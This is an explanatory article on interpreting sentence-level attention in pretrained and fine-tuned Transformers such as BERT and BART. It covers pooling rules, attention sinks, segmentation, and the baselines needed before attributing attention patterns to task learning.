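# Sentence-Level Attention in Pretrained Transformers as Evidence of Task-Specific Learning

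## What is sentence-level attention, and what could it reveal?

Sentence-level attention summarizes how a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, relates the sentences of a text to one another. A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly updates each token with information from other tokens. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, of one token's update that comes from another token. Researchers pool these weights into a matrix with a row and a column for every sentence, then compare its pattern with the structure of a task, such as which utterance answers which or which sentence holds the evidence for a claim. If the pattern matches that structure more closely after the model has trained on the task, the training may have taught the model that structure.

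Li, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, further trained the language model BART to put shuffled dialogue turns back in order. Some of their dialogues come from an online game in which players trade resources. In one, Cat asks whether anyone would part with some clay, Thomas answers "none here", and william answers "no". Both replies answer Cat's question, although only Thomas's comes right after it. Seeing that connection would help a person restore the order from a shuffled copy, so one can ask whether the tokens of william's "no" attend more to Cat's question after the training than before.

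### How a Transformer computes attention

Inside the network each token is a vector, i.e. a list of numbers. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation, the network multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how much j matters to i, and j's value carries what i will receive from it. For all tokens at once, the attention weights are

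A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Here Q is the matrix whose rows are the queries, one per token, and K is the same for the keys. Kᵀ is K transposed (rows become columns), so QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Each query or key vector has d entries. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. The entry in row i and column j of A is the attention weight from token i to token j. The output is AV, where the rows of V are the value vectors, so each token gets a weighted average of them.

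Suppose d is 64 and the query of "no" has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of three other tokens. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, more than 99.9% of the weight would go to the first token. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a range where its gradients are extremely small, which slows learning.

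The rest of a Transformer layer is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, so a model can only connect an answer with its question through attention. This makes attention weights attractive as evidence. But the connection can be indirect. The question's content can move to a comma in one layer and from the comma to the answer in a later one, so that no single weight links the two sentences.

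A model also produces many sets of attention weights. It has many layers, each containing several attention heads, which are parallel units with their own learned matrices and therefore their own A. The base version of BERT, an influential Google model described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every input. "The model's attention" refers to all of them, and they can look very different.

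The architecture determines which cells of a matrix can be non-zero. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other, in both directions. Decoders, such as the GPT models, work from left to right. They set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a decoder, william's "no" can attend to Cat's question but not the reverse, whereas an encoder could show the link in either cell or in both. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes models that combine the two, in which an encoder reads the input in both directions, a decoder writes the output from left to right, and cross-attention layers let the decoder attend to the encoder's output. BART is one of these models, and Li and colleagues used its encoder attention.

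Much of the early work on attention patterns concerns encoders. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) observe that the language-model community now focuses almost exclusively on decoders, though BERT's base version still had 90 million downloads in March 2025. They trained pairs of models that differ only in attention pattern and training objective. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text. Findings about attention in one family may therefore not hold for the other.

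### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A pretrained model has learned only from general text. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, using two exercises. In one, they hid 15% of the tokens and BERT had to predict them. In the other, called next-sentence prediction, BERT received two stretches of text and had to classify the second as the true continuation or a random substitute. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer to the pretrained model and continues training on labelled examples of a particular task. All the parameters can change, but they start from their pretrained values. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues report that every fine-tuning result in their paper takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised processor.

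Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so each head in the fine-tuned model can be compared with the same head in the pretrained one. A researcher can run the same dialogue through both models and, for example, subtract the pretrained attention weights of head 10 in layer 8 from the fine-tuned ones. But BERT had already trained at length on next-sentence prediction, which is itself a task about how sentences relate, so the pretrained model is not a blank baseline.

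### Why sentences are a useful unit

Many tasks depend on relations between sentences. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in reading comprehension, it must find the part of a passage that answers a question. We call the relations that a model must use for such a task *task-specific structure*. These relations hold between whole statements, so we can learn little about them from a single attention weight between words, such as the one from "no" to "clay".

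Pooling by sentence also makes the matrix small enough to read. A text of 600 tokens gives 360,000 weights per head, but if it has 20 sentences, the pooled matrix has only 400 cells, which a person can check against the text. Pooling removes even more cells for current reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematical reasoning traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For a trace of that length, pooling reduces some 17.7 million cells per head to about 21,000. The paper also argues that sentences are the right size because they are more coherent than tokens, often match one step of reasoning, and are less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps.

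The pooled table is the sentence-attention matrix. Each row corresponds to a querying sentence, whose tokens the layer is updating, and each column to an attended sentence, from which those tokens draw information. There are several pooling rules, and they can produce different matrices for the same head. The meaning of "sentence" also varies. Devlin and colleagues use it for any contiguous span of text, and studies of dialogue often use elementary discourse units (EDUs), which are clause-like spans no longer than a sentence.

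### From a pattern to a conclusion about learning

The argument from attention to learning usually has three steps:

1. The task requires the model to use certain relations between sentences.
2. Attention matches those relations better after training on the task than before.
3. So training taught the model the relations.

There is a gap in each of them.

The name of a task does not determine which relations between sentences a model needs to perform it. Knowing which reply belongs to which question helps to put a dialogue in order, but greetings also tend to come early and goodbyes late, and a model that had learned enough regularities like these might order many dialogues without relating any answer to any question. Next-sentence prediction is probably a clearer case. Devlin and colleagues report 97% to 98% accuracy on it, but the false continuations were random text from the corpus, so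 a model could do well by checking whether the two passages share a topic. Li and colleagues found that shuffling dialogues completely at random brought very limited improvements, and turned to gentler versions, such as shuffling only three utterances and leaving the rest in place. Full shuffling may have been too hard to learn from, or it may have rewarded the wrong cues; the result is consistent with both explanations.

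Attention may match linguistic structure for a trivial reason. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, looked for heads in the small version of GPT-2, an early decoder, whose attention follows grammatical dependencies such as the link between a verb and its object. In the best head, 42% of the attention (excluding the first token) connected words in a dependency relation. But this head's attention depended less on content than that of any other head in the model. It simply attends to the previous token, and neighbouring tokens in their corpus have a 42% chance of being in such a relation.

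Some matches are meaningful, but identifying them requires comparing a head's accuracy with a simple baseline. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared BERT's heads with rules that always pick the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, one head found the right verb 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best such rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head reached 70.4%, but always picking the next word reached 70.2%.

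Dialogue has the same problem, because most utterances respond to the one just before. In the study by Li and colleagues, the attach-to-previous baseline, which links every unit to its predecessor without using a model, scored 56.8 out of 100 against human annotations. When heads were selected without annotated examples, BART's attention scored at best 56.6 before the ordering task and 57.2 after it. This 0.6-point improvement is tiny compared with the baseline's score.

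An attention pattern may also have been learned during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022), Huber and Carenini found discourse structure in much the same heads whichever task the model had been fine-tuned on, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments. A pattern might even require no learning at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier using the internal activations of a fully randomised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy.

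The last gap is between the attention weights and the output, since a large weight can have very little effect. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, a special token that marks where a stretch of text ends. They then estimated how much BERT's predictions would change if each weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, the estimates for the separator were very small. They interpret attention to the separator as a kind of "no-op" that occurs when a head has nothing relevant to link. The first token is the counterpart in GPT-2, and it received 57% of all attention in Vig and Belinkov's data. Such tokens are now called attention sinks. If a pooled matrix counts a sink as part of a sentence, that sentence will look important, and a shift in its column during fine-tuning could have almost no effect on the model's output.

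### Three claims in one phrase

"The model learned the structure" can mean any of the following:

- Attention correlates with the structure.
- Training on the task produced the correlation.
- The model uses the attention pattern to produce its output.

Different kinds of claims about neural networks need different evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort these claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation is enough to support claims that two things are associated. Claims about the effects of a change require evidence from making that change and observing the result, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case require still stronger evidence.

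Observation and a sensible baseline are enough to establish a correlation, but showing that training produced it requires varying the training. One can compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but the change might come from more training of any kind, or from seeing more dialogue. A model given the same amount of training on a different task is a better comparison. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with task-relevant documents in their input later put more attention on such context than the other fine-tuned models in the comparison, in all four subject areas tested. This is evidence about how training changes attention, but it doesn't show whether the extra attention improves the answers.

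To test whether the model uses this attention, we have to intervene inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues note that attention weights do not necessarily imply causal links, so they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In the dialogue case, we would block the attention from the replies to Cat's question and see whether the model still gets the order right.

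The claims about training and about use are independent. Fine-tuning might strengthen a link that has no effect on the output. The model might also depend heavily on a link that pretraining had already established, in which case comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would show no change. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that ablation, i.e. disabling part of a model, can leave behaviour intact because other pathways compensate. So if the model still produces the right order with one head disabled, that head may have been responsible for the order when it was active.

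## How are token weights turned into sentence weights?

In each head, the attention from a querying sentence of m tokens to an attended sentence of n tokens is an m × n block of weights. Pooling reduces this block to a single number, and the choice of pooling rule can reverse which of two sentences seems to matter more.

### Three pooling rules

Let B be the sum of all the weights in the block. The three rules in use are:

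- *Share*: B/m. Add up the weights over the attended tokens and average over the querying tokens.
- *Mean*: B/(mn). Average over all pairs of tokens.
- *Total*: B. Add up over both sides.

Clark and colleagues used the share rule to convert token weights into word weights, because BERT splits about 8% of the words in their data into several tokens. Each row still sums to 1 under this rule, so each cell is the fraction of the querying word's attention that goes to the attended word. *Logion* (Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule for a BERT model of premodern Greek. The rule can be applied to sentences unchanged, although sentences vary in length far more than words do.

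The mean rule is more common for longer units. Li and colleagues applied it to the units of a dialogue, and Bogdan and colleagues to the sentences of reasoning traces. Each cell is the average weight between a token of one sentence and a token of the other. The rows don't sum to 1, so a cell can't be read as a fraction of a sentence's attention.

The total rule comes from Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2020), in *Do We Really Need That Many Parameters In Transformer For Extractive Summarization?*, who needed to convert a matrix between EDUs into one between sentences. They wrote it as

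A_s = I A_e Iᵀ

A_e is the EDU matrix and A_s is the sentence matrix. I is a membership matrix, not the identity matrix, with a row for each sentence and a column for each EDU. An entry is 1 if the EDU belongs to the sentence and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by I on the left adds up the rows that belong to each sentence, and multiplying by Iᵀ on the right does the same for the columns. Xiao and colleagues built A_e from discourse trees and kept it fixed, so they were not pooling learned attention weights, but the algebra is the same with tokens in place of EDUs. Each row of A_s then sums to the number of smaller units in the querying sentence. The news articles in their study averaged 70.2 EDUs and 27.2 sentences, so a typical row would sum to about 2.6.

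The three results differ only by the factors m and n, so whether the choice matters depends on which sentence we hold fixed. If we fix the querying sentence and compare the sentences it attends to, share and total rank them identically, and only the mean rule can disagree, because it divides by n. If we fix the attended sentence and compare the sentences that attend to it, share and mean agree, while the total rule favours long querying sentences.

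### How sentence length changes the ranking

Suppose a querying token gives 0.2 of its attention to sentence A, which has 2 tokens, and 0.4 to sentence B, which has 8. Summing the token weights ranks B first, with 0.4 against 0.2, but averaging them ranks A first, with 0.10 per token against 0.05.

The sum and the mean are both correct, but they measure different things. The sum measures how much of the attention went to a sentence, which favours long sentences even when a head has no preference. A head that spread its attention evenly over a text of N tokens would give a sentence of n tokens a sum of n/N, so B would get four times as much as A. The mean removes this advantage, since every sentence would get 1/N. In the example, B received only twice as much as A, so the head favours A relative to an even spread.

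The mean rule has the opposite problem. It gives a long sentence too little weight when a head uses only one of its tokens. Suppose a 30-token sentence contains a number that a later calculation uses, and a head puts 0.3 of its attention on that number and none on the other 29 tokens. The sentence's mean is only 0.01, because the average includes the 29 tokens that received no attention. A two-token sentence such as "Wait." would score higher with 0.04 of the attention, which gives a mean of 0.02.

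I don't think any rule is right for all tasks, so it is sensible to compute both share and mean, and to distrust any finding that holds under only one of them.

### Attention sinks

Now suppose that 0.15 of A's 0.2 falls on an attention sink. If we drop that token, A has one token left, with a weight of 0.05. B still has an average of 0.05, so the two sentences tie:

| Treatment | A | B | Ranked first |
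|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.05 | A |
| Sum, sink dropped | 0.05 | 0.40 | B |
| Average, sink dropped | 0.05 | 0.05 | Tie |

One token can matter this much because the units are often short. The game dialogues that Li and colleagues analysed average 11 units and 50 tokens, or fewer than five tokens per unit. The reasoning traces of Bogdan and colleagues have about 29 tokens per sentence, which dilutes the effect of a single sink but doesn't remove it.

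Sinks in real models are large. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer. Sinks also vary between heads. *Surgery* (2026) finds a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. A single correction for the whole model would therefore be wrong for many of its heads.

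*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a threshold test for finding sinks. A token is a sink if the total attention it receives from all querying tokens exceeds τ times the average total over all tokens. One earlier study set τ to 1,000. But every row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so that average is always exactly 1, and no token can receive more than the number of rows. With τ at 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink by this definition, so the threshold has to be far lower for a 50-token dialogue.

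The survey defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but carries little information. In BERT the usual sinks are the separator and the special token at the start of the input; in decoders they are the first token, strong delimiters and words with little meaning. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's early heads often attend to the start token, the middle ones to the separator, and the deep ones to full stops and commas. Punctuation is awkward for sentence-level work because, unlike the start token and the separator, it is inside the sentences.

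### Why sinks form

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so its attention must go somewhere even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, to do well on tasks where a model should respond only at a trigger token, a softmax model must put nearly all its attention on a sink at every non-trigger position. The paper also reports that a model with one layer and one head, tested on 1,000 examples, put almost all its attention on the first token wherever there was no trigger. When the researchers replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to 1, the model did comparably well with almost no attention on the first token.

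This explains why a sink exists, but not why it is so often the first token. In a decoder, every later token can attend to the first token, which never receives information from any other. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes it a natural place for surplus attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are unusually short, which by itself would produce low scores. But they form small angles with the queries of other tokens, which keeps the scores high. The paper compares these keys to biases, constants that a model adds regardless of its input.

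Attention sinks form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three components: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position signal, and structure in the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or relocated the sink. Other models lack at least one of these components but still have sinks, so a method for locating or removing sinks in one architecture may not work in another.

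Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful to the model. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. Attending to the first token reduces this mixing. This explanation fits the "no-op" reading that Clark and colleagues gave for BERT's separator, and if it is right, we lose little by leaving sinks out of a sentence matrix. However, according to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process both images and text carries structured, global information that affects the output. I would therefore check each model before assuming that its sinks carry no useful information.

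Some newer models avoid the problem. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a gate that depends on the querying token scales the attention output, so a head with nothing to contribute can reduce its output without a sink. The paper's gated models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, showed no attention sink. Their sentence matrices should be easier to read, but the weights still sum to 1 when the gate is almost closed, so a matrix can show strong attention to a sentence whose information barely gets through. Interpreting these matrices therefore requires the gate values as well as the weights.

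### Dropping, renormalising or keeping special tokens

There are three ways to handle special tokens and other sinks.

**Dropping** a token means deleting its column before pooling and, under the mean rule, leaving it out of the sentence's length. In the example, deleting the sink but still dividing A's remaining 0.05 by 2 gives 0.025, so B wins instead of tying. If the token is in a querying sentence, its row should be deleted too. Clark and colleagues found that heads processing BERT's separators direct more than 90% of their attention to the separators themselves, so including those rows would lower the sentence's attention to everything else.

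Dropping the separator and start tokens can have very little effect. Clark and colleagues ignored both when they scored heads on grammar, and report that this did not significantly change the accuracy of most heads. But they only needed to know which word each querying word attended to most. A sentence matrix also depends on the sizes of the weights, so it is more sensitive to dropping tokens.

Some decoders receive no special start marker. In these, the first word of the first sentence may become the attention sink, making the opening sentence look important in nearly every row. Dropping that word solves most of the problem but also removes a little real content.

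**Renormalising** means dividing the remaining weights by their sum so that each row adds up to 1 again. The order of operations matters here. Consider a querying sentence of two tokens, a sink, and sentences A and B:

| | Sink | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If we renormalise each token first, token 1 gives all its attention to A, and token 2 gives 0.25 to A and 0.75 to B. The average is about 0.63 for A and 0.38 for B. If we average first and then renormalise, A gets 0.27 and B gets 0.73. Renormalising first raises token 1's weight on A from a negligible 0.02 to 1. If attention to the sink means that the head is idle, this gives an idle token as much influence on the average as any other token, so averaging first is usually better.

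Keeping the sink as its own column avoids both problems. Under the share rule, the rows still sum to 1, and a reader can see how much attention is left for the sentences. The separate column also helps when comparing two versions of a model. If training moves 0.1 of a head's attention away from the sink, the weights on several sentences may rise together, and a renormalised matrix would hide the reason. I'd keep the column by default, then rerun the analysis with the sink removed.

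No way of handling punctuation inside sentences is fully satisfactory. A full stop may receive attention only because no other token is relevant, but it may also hold information that the model has gathered from its sentence. Computing the matrix both with and without punctuation is therefore worthwhile.

### Where one sentence ends and the next begins

Turning token weights into sentence weights requires knowing the sentence boundaries. A rule that splits at every full stop will cut "3.14" in half, and mathematical text, code and chat messages often have no full stops where a reader would want a boundary. Tokens can also straddle boundaries, since some tokenizers merge a full stop and the line break after it into one token.

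Boundary errors affect the pooling rules differently. Suppose a segmenter merges sentence A from the example (2 tokens, 0.2 of the attention) with a neighbour of 6 tokens that gets no attention. The sum stays at 0.2, but the average falls from 0.10 to 0.025, which moves A from first place to below B.

Li and colleagues measured how much such errors lower performance. Most of their experiments use boundaries marked by human annotators, but they also trained an automatic segmenter on 50 dialogues. It found 93.4% of the true units, and 96.0% of the units it produced were correct. When they used these units instead of the annotated ones, the score of the best head in their fine-tuned model fell from 59.5 to 52.6 out of 100. A single missed boundary merges two units, which can make every link to or from either of them wrong.

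The attach-to-previous baseline fell even more, from 56.8 to 48.9. Heads that the researchers had selected without annotated examples beat this baseline by 0.4 points with human segmentation and by 2.2 with automatic segmentation. Comparing a score from automatic segmentation with a baseline from human segmentation is therefore not very informative.

Automatic discourse parsers sometimes produce trees that conflict with sentence boundaries, grouping an EDU with material from a neighbouring sentence before grouping it with the rest of its own. This is partly why Xiao and colleagues pooled the EDU matrix instead of working directly from the tree. Pooling keeps a strong connection between the two sentences.

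### Merging directions, heads and layers

An encoder produces two attention weights for each pair of sentences, one for each direction. *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a method that averages the two, because it treats attention as a measure of how closely two units are related. Averaging is reasonable for building an undirected tree, but it loses the distinction between a reply attending to a question and the question attending to the reply. In a decoder, one of the two weights is always zero, so averaging just halves the other.

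The share rule works badly with this step. If a head spreads its attention evenly over N tokens, the weight from a 2-token sentence to an 8-token sentence is 8/N, but the weight in the other direction is 2/N, purely because the sentences differ in length. The mean rule gives 1/N in both directions, so it is safer both for symmetrising and for judging which direction is stronger.

Li and colleagues kept only one direction because an utterance can't depend on a later one. Their formula sets a cell to zero whenever its row number is larger than its column number. If the rows are the querying sentences, as they are here, this removes the cells where a reply attends to something earlier, so reusing the formula would mean zeroing the other cells instead. A third option is to keep both directions and learn how much weight to give each. Clark and colleagues did this in a small classifier that predicts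 grammatical links from attention, with a separate coefficient for each direction in each head.

Averaging over heads loses more information. Imagine a layer of 16 heads in which one gives 0.9 of its attention to the sentence with the answer and each of the others gives it 0.05. The average is 0.10, which looks unremarkable. Bogdan and colleagues show a real case in layer 36 of the reasoning model they studied, where one head has sharp peaks of attention on particular sentences. Averaging it with the other 39 heads in the layer would flatten those peaks.

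On the other hand, averaging reduces the risk of picking a head that did well by luck. Li and colleagues compared single heads with layer averages, choosing the best of each on a few annotated dialogues. On the dialogues whose structure their method could in principle recover completely, the results for BART were:

| Annotated dialogues | Pretrained, single head | Pretrained, layer average | Fine-tuned, single head | Fine-tuned, layer average |
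|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 58.3 |
| 30 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 59.8 |
| 50 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 68.1 | 59.9 |

The fine-tuned version here is the one that learned to reorder dialogues from the same game. For the pretrained model, layer averages were better until there were 50 examples to choose with. For the fine-tuned model, single heads were always better, and by 8.2 points with 50 examples. Someone who looked only at layer averages would conclude that fine-tuning had made the match with discourse structure worse. (How to choose a head fairly is a question for the next section.)

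The order of these steps rarely matters. All three pooling rules are linear, so averaging the heads before pooling gives the same matrix as averaging them afterwards. The order does matter if we renormalise each head or take a maximum.

### Documents that exceed the model's input limit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and many documents are longer. Huber and Carenini therefore use sliding windows. For a document of m tokens and a model that accepts t, they run the model on tokens 1 to t, then on 2 to t + 1, and continue one token at a time to the end, for a total of m − t + 1 windows. They add up the attention matrices in a large document matrix and divide each cell by the number of windows that contained that pair of tokens. They then pool the tokens into EDUs.

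The division is necessary because the number of windows two tokens share varies widely. A 2,000-token document has 1,489 windows of 512 tokens. Two adjacent tokens in the middle appear together in 511 of them, but two tokens that are 500 apart share only 12, and the first two tokens share only one. Estimates for distant pairs therefore use much less data.

Tokens that are 512 or more positions apart never share a window, so their cells have a count of zero and the division is undefined. These cells are missing values, even if an analyst fills them with zeros, because the model could not connect the two tokens. This is a serious limitation for questions about long-range links.

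The rows of the document matrix also stop summing to 1. A token in the middle of a long document shares windows with up to 511 tokens on each side. If attention is even, each of those cells averages 1/512, so the row sums to almost 2. The first token's row still sums to 1, because that token appears in only one window. The rows therefore need to be renormalised before they are compared as shares. In a decoder, nearly every token is also at some point the first in a window, and so the likely sink, which would spread the sink over the whole document.

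Recent models accept far longer inputs, so most texts fit into a single pass and don't need windows. The obstacle is now the size of the token matrices. The model that Bogdan and colleagues used has 1,920 heads, which together produce 34 billion weights for a trace of average length, or 68 gigabytes at two bytes each. The pooled matrices have only about 40 million cells in total, so it makes sense to pool each head's weights as soon as they are available and then discard the token matrix.

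### Getting hold of the weights

Current software often doesn't store the attention weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention fuse the attention computation into one program on the graphics processor. They work through the matrix in small blocks, keep running totals for the softmax, and write out only the result AV. PyTorch's standard function for scaled dot-product attention also returns the output without the weights. To obtain them, a researcher can switch to a slower implementation that builds the full matrix (called "eager" in Hugging Face's Transformers library), or save the queries and keys and recompute the weights one block at a time. The recomputation has to apply the same mask and position encoding as the model, or the weights will differ from those the model used.

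No such workaround exists for closed models, because their public interfaces return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no attention weights. One can run a closed model's text through an open model, but the resulting attention matrix describes how the open model processes that text.

Even with open weights, some layers have no full matrix to pool, because hybrid architectures replace part of their attention layers with layers that need less compute. Local-attention layers have weights only within a fixed distance, so the cells for distant sentences are zero by design. Linear-attention and state-space layers compress the earlier text into a running state and compute no softmax weights. If a 48-layer hybrid keeps full attention in every fourth layer, a sentence-attention analysis covers 12 layers, and information can pass between sentences in the other 36 without appearing in any matrix.

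## What should a sentence-level pattern be compared with?

A sentence-attention matrix nearly always shows some pattern, whether or not the model has learned anything about the task. Suppose that BART, after training on the ordering task, attends strongly from william's "no" to Cat's question. It may have done so before that training. It may attend just as strongly to any sentence two places back, or the pattern may come from exposure to more game chat rather than from the ordering task itself. Each explanation implies what another matrix should look like, so a researcher can test it by computing that matrix.

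### Position

Consider a decoder with no preferences at all, which spreads each token's attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. For four sentences of one token each, its matrix is:

| Querying sentence | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sentence 1 receives a mean attention of (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 0.36 from later sentences, sentence 2 receives (1/3 + 1/4)/2 = 0.29, and sentence 3 receives 0.25. Sentence 1 therefore looks the most important, although the model has learned nothing.

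*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that more tokens attend back to an early position than to a late one. Taking the mean removes that advantage, but early sentences still have an advantage because the first few querying tokens divide their attention among few tokens, and the resulting large weights go only to the very first sentences. If attention is even, sentence j in a text of N one-token sentences receives (H_N − H_j)/(N − j) on average, where H_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 144 sentences, the average length of the traces in *Thought Anchors*, this is 0.032 for the first sentence and 0.007 for the second to last. Multiplying each weight, before pooling, by the number of tokens that the querying token can see corrects for this, because even attention then gives 1 in every permitted cell.

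Stacking layers strengthens the bias. In the example, sentence 4 takes 25% of its information from sentence 1 after one layer of even attention. The share rises to 52% after two layers, because sentences 2 and 3 already contain information from sentence 1, and to 72% after three. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified decoder made only of attention layers, this share approaches 100% with depth, regardless of the text. They also show that position encodings based on the distance between tokens counteract the bias within a layer by favouring nearby tokens.

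So one has to measure the position profile of a real decoder. A simple method is to average each cell of the attention matrix over many texts of similar length and subtract these averages from the matrix of interest. In question answering, running the same text with an empty question serves a similar purpose.

Encoders have no causal mask, so uniform attention gives all their cells the same value. But their heads can still learn to attend to the previous sentence regardless of its content, so a baseline that uses only position, such as attach-to-previous, is just as necessary for them.

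### Random weights

Unlike a position rule, a randomly initialised model reflects the words and the full architecture. It has the same layers, mask and tokenizer as the trained model, and the researcher pools its attention in the same way, but it has not been trained.

Models with random attention layers can still do well on a task. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the random attention and feed-forward layers of an untrained GPT-2 and trained only the parts around them, such as the input and output layers. The model classified 91.7% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.0% with pretrained layers, and it compared two strings of bits perfectly. Tokens could exchange information only through the frozen random layers, although training the input layer can still change where those layers attend. High accuracy on a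 task is therefore poor evidence that the attention layers have learned it.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three recent models for interpretable features in their activations, then repeated the search on randomly initialised copies. On its scale 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 |
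| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 |

Without training, each model still achieved between about a third and a half of its margin over chance. The paper's explanation is that similar words have similar input vectors, and random layers preserve some of this similarity. The same could happen with attention between sentences that share words. The paper used only one random seed, so we don't know how much the untrained scores would vary across seeds.

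There are also several ways to randomise a model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried some of them on Pythia, a family of open research models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. In many settings, the features of trained and random models had similar interpretability scores. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's initial, untrained weights did.

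The choice of random weights probably matters a great deal for attention. A new model usually starts with small weights, so its query–key scores are small and its attention is nearly even. Random weights with the trained model's variance can produce much sharper attention, which makes them a stricter control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests options such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint.

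The position rule and the random model can give very different impressions of the same result. In *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Huber and Carenini built discourse trees from attention between EDUs. On news articles, the best head of pretrained BERT attached 45.3% of EDUs to the right parent, compared with 13.3% for the best head of a random BERT and 40.4% for linking every EDU to the previous one. Pretrained BERT was therefore far ahead of the random model but only 4.9 points ahead of the position rule. When they scored how the trees group EDUs into larger spans, pretrained BERT reached 35.7, random BERT 25.5, and the position-only tree 9.3, so the random model was the harder control. It is best to run both controls and judge the result by the smaller gap.

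### Training on something else

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version controls for what the model learned in pretraining, but not for the general effects of further training. Controlling for those as well requires a second model, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights for the same number of steps, but on another task or on the same texts with shuffled labels. For the ordering task, shuffled labels would mean giving each dialogue a random target order.

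Suppose a head matches the annotated links 50% of the time in the pretrained model, 58% after training on the ordering task and 55% after training with shuffled labels. Then only 3 of the 8 percentage points gained are specific to the task. Shuffled labels aren't a perfect control, since a large model may memorise them, and memorising could change its attention in ways that training on the correct labels would not.

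Fine-tuning from random weights separates the contributions of pretraining and task data. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, did this for several tasks, including QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) and MNLI (does one sentence follow from the other, contradict it, or neither?):

| BERT version | QNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
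| Pretrained only | 52.8 | 31.7 |
| Fine-tuned from random weights | 49.5 | 61.0 |
| Fine-tuned from pretrained weights | 84.4 | 78.6 |

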